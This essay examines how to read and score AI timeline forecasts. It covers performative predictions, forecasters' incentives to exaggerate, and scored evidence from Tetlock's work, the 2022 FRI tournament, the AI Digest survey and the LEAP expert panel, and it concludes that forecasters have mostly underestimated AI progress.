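Sometimes a forecaster can't report a probability they believe, because publishing any forecast would change the outcome and make that forecast wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many COVID-19 cases above 50%. A forecast above 50% leads to distancing and few cases, while a lower one leads to no distancing and many cases. The same could happen with a warning about an AI accident. If someone gives the accident a 90% chance and a government acts on the warning in time to prevent it, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81.

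Boeken and colleagues address this problem by forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. A forecaster could give the chance of an accident if the government restricts a certain kind of AI system, and the chance if it doesn't. Publishing these numbers may change what the government does, but it doesn't make them wrong, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's decision whether to restrict.

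Even then, ordinary proper scoring rules don't guarantee honesty. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of an accident both with and without a restriction. The true chance is 40% without it and 1% with it, and the government will impose the restriction if the forecast without it exceeds 50%. If the forecaster honestly says 40%, the government does nothing and the expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster says 60% instead, the government imposes the restriction. The organiser can then score only the 1% forecast, which has an expected score of about 0.01, and can't test the false 60%.

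One of Boeken and colleagues' solutions is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true chance, so that forecasters gain nothing by making events more predictable. The organiser can't observe the true chance, but can sometimes estimate the squared gap. If two independent events have the same true chance f and the same forecast p, and their outcomes are y₁ and y₂ (1 for Yes and 0 for No), then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − f)² on average. This could work for repeated events such as minor software failures, but not for the arrival of AGI, which happens only once.

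### Reading timeline statements

Company leaders, critics and advocacy groups often give their timelines in interviews and speeches, where nobody scores the forecasts. This makes k in the formula close to zero, so speakers can exaggerate as much as their audience will believe.

Outside stakes can push forecasts in either direction. A chief executive may want investors to expect AGI soon and legislators to think it is too far off to regulate. A group campaigning for regulation may attract more donations if the danger seems near, while a critic who has built an audience by attacking AI hype may lose readers by conceding that progress is fast. The critic and the campaigner warrant as much caution as the executive, though any of them may be right. Hassabis, for example, had an obvious commercial interest when he predicted a solution to a Millennium problem, and he was nearly right.

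If readers know whether a forecaster gains from high or low numbers, they can infer a likely upper or lower limit on the forecaster's real belief, even without knowing how large the stake is. A person who gains from high numbers has no reason to report less than they believe. If an executive who is raising money gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030, their real belief is probably 20% or lower. Likewise, if a critic known for doubting AI gives it 60%, their real belief is probably 60% or higher.

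When leaders predict their own company's releases, they are partly announcing a plan, and a correct prediction may show only that they carried it out. Questions about results they have little control over, such as a rival's score on an independent benchmark, test their judgement better.

Survey organisers can ask forecasters to declare their employers, investments, funders and bets before they answer, and then report results separately for people with and without a stake. Forecasters who can influence a question's outcome should not be eligible for a prize on that question. Groups that campaign for a policy should give one forecast with the policy and one without it, so that their warning doesn't look mistaken if a government takes their advice.

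## Evidence from forecasting studies and from scored AI forecasts

Forecasters with nothing to gain from exaggerating can still be badly wrong. Researchers have measured this best in politics, where they have scored tens of thousands of forecasts, some after 25 years. Scored AI forecasts mostly date from 2022 or later and cover a few dozen questions at most, many of which depend on the same progress in language models.

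### Famous experts and obscure ones

Over about two decades, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They gave more than 82,000 probabilities, mostly for whether a quantity would go up, go down or stay about the same. Tetlock scored them with a version of the Brier score and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

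The average expert did little or no better than someone who gave all three answers the same probability. There was no field in which the experts clearly beat a simple rule that extended recent trends. The best human forecasters predicted about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 47% for the best statistical models.

In Tetlock's study, experts who appeared in the media more often were more overconfident and less accurate. Tetlock had promised everyone anonymity, so a bold answer couldn't bring them publicity, and the famous experts were probably reporting what they believed. Journalists may seek out confident experts, or experts may become more confident after years of sounding certain in public. In either case, removing the incentive to exaggerate wouldn't have made the most quoted experts accurate.

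### What the Good Judgment Project randomised

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions on world events, most of which resolved within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without a short course in probability.

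Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year, and that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment cites this trial as the strongest randomised evidence it knows of that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but random assignment rules out the possibility that better forecasters chose to join teams.

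Volunteers received a gift certificate for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. They also competed for places on a leaderboard and for promotion to superforecaster, which went to the top 2% each year. This prize could tempt people to gamble on extreme forecasts, but most gamblers who reached the top 2% by luck would have fallen out of it the next year. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%, and scores in successive years correlated at about 0.65. These figures somewhat overstate how lasting their skill was, because the project put new superforecasters into teams with each other, which made them more accurate.

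The superforecasters' advantage was large. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which Mellers and colleagues compared how well superforecasters and regular forecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. But AI timeline forecasts often look decades ahead, and a tournament of questions that resolve within a year can't show who is good at those.

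### Forecasts 25 years ahead

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, even over short periods. The accuracy of border predictions also fell faster as they reached further into the future.

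Astral Codex Ten calls this study the one bright spot in research on long-term forecasting. It is weak support for AI timelines, though, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. They also recalculated the results as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, so a single event could have changed the conclusion even after 25 years.

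### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of these concerned AI's abilities. Three were about performance on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and the fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

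| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts' forecasts were closer. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, that would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But if all four were a single outcome, that language models improved quickly, the ratio would be between 2 and 4.

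The climate questions also make the experts' lead on AI less impressive. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly.

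Across all the tournament's resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Tetlock's experts had also failed to beat this kind of rule decades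 earlier.

FRI also wanted to know whether people who made accurate short-run forecasts held different views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero. With at most 169 people, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so the data can rule out a strong link but not a weak one. Luck in the short-run scores also makes a link harder to detect. If half of the variation in measured accuracy were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. So far, the tournament doesn't show whether people who fear AI forecast better or worse than people who don't.

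The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Most of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Respondents were probably more inclined to expect fast progress than a typical group of experts would be.

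The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2025. Starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model. The last column gives the rise forecasters expected as a percentage of the actual rise, so a figure below 100% means they underestimated it.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected rise as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
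| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The group was very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They were forecasting companies' behaviour as well as AI's ability, and Epoch AI thinks they overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish.

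Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. The outdated starting figure explains only part of the gap, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Its forecasts of AI's effects were therefore less accurate than most of its benchmark forecasts, and some were too low and others too high.

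These results are for the group's forecasts, each of which is the median of all respondents' medians, according to AI Futures Project. A group median can be much more accurate than its members' own forecasts, as it was in the 2022 tournament, so a good group result doesn't mean that a typical respondent did well.

People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, though the group with later dates did slightly, but not significantly, better. Epoch AI points out that someone who expects benchmark scores to rise quickly can still think machines will take a long time to surpass humans, if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy didn't settle the larger disagreement.

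### The expert panel's first results

Tetlock and Karger (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that LEAP has 339 experts. Most of its questions are still open, but events have overtaken several of its forecasts.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher. A commenter on the post noted that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five; the median expert had in effect expected two in 2026. Progress was clearly faster than the panel expected, but a single problem changes the score by almost seven points.

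Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI timelines who is also on the panel, puts the score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%, which would be eight of 15 problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this and other forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

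The review is not a neutral sample, because Todd chose which forecasts to include after seeing the outcomes and had argued in early 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. It does include Todd's own misses. It also includes a cautious forecast that has been correct so far, since most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now and there haven't been any.

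The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were closer. In April and May 2026 it forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to FRI. That was more than four fifths of the rise the median expert expected for the year, with over seven months left. Todd had forecast six hours and in late October considered that forecast on track.

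On a related question, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts did. They may have learned from their earlier errors, although different people took part in the two projects.

The forecasts on the Millennium problems have no official result yet. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 20%, but they disagreed widely. According to LEAP, a quarter gave at least 50%, and a quarter gave 10% or less. AI researchers outside the panel were even more sceptical. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

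### A 5% forecast and two proofs

In summer 2026, top forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof and a version of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's agents had needed 88 hours.

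In October OpenAI announced a solution to another of the problems, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. The physicist David Gross leads a group of five specialists checking the 1,147-page solution, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). On 20 November, the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI.

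Few forecasters expected the Riemann proof so soon. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035. In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for an AI solving any Millennium problem on its own was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered, and that question also requires publication in a journal.

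If any one of the proofs counts, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Astral Codex Ten mentions the 5% in passing and doesn't give the exact question. If the question required the Clay Institute to recognise the solution within the year, 5% was too high, because the institute waits two years before recognising a solution.

About one in 20 events given a 5% chance will happen, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Two solutions in a year look much worse for the forecasters than one, but only if the solutions were independent. If solutions arrived independently at a steady rate, a 5% chance of at least one would imply only about a 1 in 790 chance of two or more. But if a single advance in AI could bring several problems within reach, the chance of two or more could be almost as high as 5%. A shared advance is the more realistic assumption,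 because in under eleven weeks two rival companies solved two problems that had been open for generations.

### One large miss or a failing method?

Astral Codex Ten gives two possible explanations for the run of low forecasts. The forecasters' methods may be sound, with a single large miss affecting many questions at once. Or their usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusts slightly, may not work for AI.

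The Millennium forecasts look like products of that method. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At a steady rate, that implies a chance of about 4% in any one year and about 19% from the time of LEAP's survey to the end of 2030, close to the forecasts of 5% and 20%. Many panellists who gave low probabilities cited the single solution in 25 years, although the prize rules also lowered their estimates. The match may be partly a coincidence, but an estimate based on how fast human mathematicians worked leaves out AI, the main thing that had changed.

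Dan Mayland told FRI that the problems had been around for about 100 years on average and only one had been solved, but gave this base rate less weight than Hassabis' statement and the general pace of AI progress. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the median.

A rough calculation shows how far the record can separate the two explanations. It contains 14 outcomes on which AI either beat or fell short of the typical forecast: the four from the 2022 tournament, the six in the AI Digest table, and LEAP's or Todd's figures for LiveCodeBench Pro, FrontierMath, work tasks and revenue. AI progressed faster than expected on 13 of them and slower on one, SWE-Bench Verified. (The METR and Millennium questions are still open.)

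Suppose AI beats the typical forecast half the time if the method is sound, and 80% of the time if it is biased. Each fast outcome then multiplies the odds of bias by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each slow one multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If all 14 outcomes were independent, the 13 fast ones and one slow one would together multiply the odds by 1.6¹³ × 0.4, or about 180.

They clearly aren't independent. FrontierMath and AI revenue each appear twice, and better language models raise almost every score in the list. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

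n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. The table shrinks the evidence in proportion. The last column is for someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely.

| Correlation between outcomes | Equivalent independent outcomes | Odds that the method is biased | Probability of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 180 to 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 4 to 1 | 81% |
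| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The true correlation is uncertain, but 0.5 is plausible for benchmarks that respond to the same new models. At that level, the equivalent number can never exceed two, so asking about 100 more benchmarks over the same period would hardly help. Agreement between forecasting methods has the same weakness, because the people behind them have been watching the same AI systems improve. This applies to Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it.

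Forecasts from later periods are better evidence of bias than forecasts on additional benchmarks. If forecasters' methods are sound and they know how the last round turned out, their next errors should be as likely to go one way as the other. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022, as did LEAP's experts and superforecasters in 2025. Top forecasters did so again in summer 2026, if their question didn't depend on the Clay Institute. Three misses in a row in this direction would happen one time in eight by luck, and they favour bias over luck by 1.6³, or about 4 to 1. The AI Digest group's benchmark forecasts for 2025 weaken this case because they were fairly accurate.

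The record therefore favours the view that the usual method fails for AI, but the odds are closer to 4 to 1 than 180 to 1. They would pass 20 to 1 only after seven fast rounds in a row, and by then AI may have reached many of the milestones people most want to forecast.

Forecasters may also correct the bias before anyone can prove it exists. Todd attributes the early misses partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and reports more accurate forecasts after correcting for this at the end of 2025. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's panellists also revised their forecasts of AI's importance in 2040, made on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters raised their forecasts by an average of 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20.

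Making every AI forecast more aggressive is a poor fix because it would have worsened the forecasts of SWE-Bench, public concern and economic effects. FRI researchers told Astral Codex Ten about a similar problem with AI forecasters. When asked to assume fast AI progress, these systems give higher numbers on every AI question without working out what that progress would imply for each.

### Honest error and gaming

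Most of the forecasts in these studies predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Exaggerating progress to attract attention or funding would have produced the opposite error, so hype can't be the main cause. Caution is harder to rule out. Forecasters who stay close to the consensus to protect their reputations, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, would also predict too little progress when AI surprises everybody, and their low forecasts would look exactly like those of people who sincerely relied on base rates.

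Company leaders had the strongest stakes but did comparatively well. Todd finds that they were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, since what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. They could have exaggerated slightly or honestly underestimated delays. Nobody collected their private forecasts, which would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

None of these studies set out to detect gaming, and most could do so only in part:

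- Tetlock's study removed most of the motive by keeping experts anonymous. To measure gaming, a researcher would have to compare those private answers with the same experts' public predictions.
- The Good Judgment Project could expose people who gambled for rank, because their luck would run out the following year. But all its volunteers competed for recognition, so it had no group without that incentive for comparison.
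- The 2022 tournament collected people's own forecasts separately from their guesses about others, but that can't reveal whether someone overstated a risk to persuade people.
- The AI Digest survey had both named and anonymous forecasters. Its organisers could check whether the named ones were bolder, but bolder people may also be more willing to give their names.

LEAP is best placed to look for outside stakes because it records where its panellists work and follows them over time. On the Millennium question, its 57 industry professionals gave forecasts similar to those of computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. If the industry professionals had heavily promoted their companies' prospects, their forecasts should have been higher. The comparison isn't conclusive, because inside information may also have moved their honest forecasts up or down.

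An experiment could separate these explanations. LEAP could tell a random half of its experts that it will publish their names beside their forecasts, and promise the other half anonymity. Inside information and honest mistakes would be equally common in both halves, so a consistent difference in their answers would show the effect of publicity. Forecasts on the Millennium question varied so much that, with about 170 people in each half, the experiment would reliably detect only shifts of at least about nine percentage points. Asking several questions would reveal smaller shifts, provided the answers didn't all depend on the same beliefs about AI progress.
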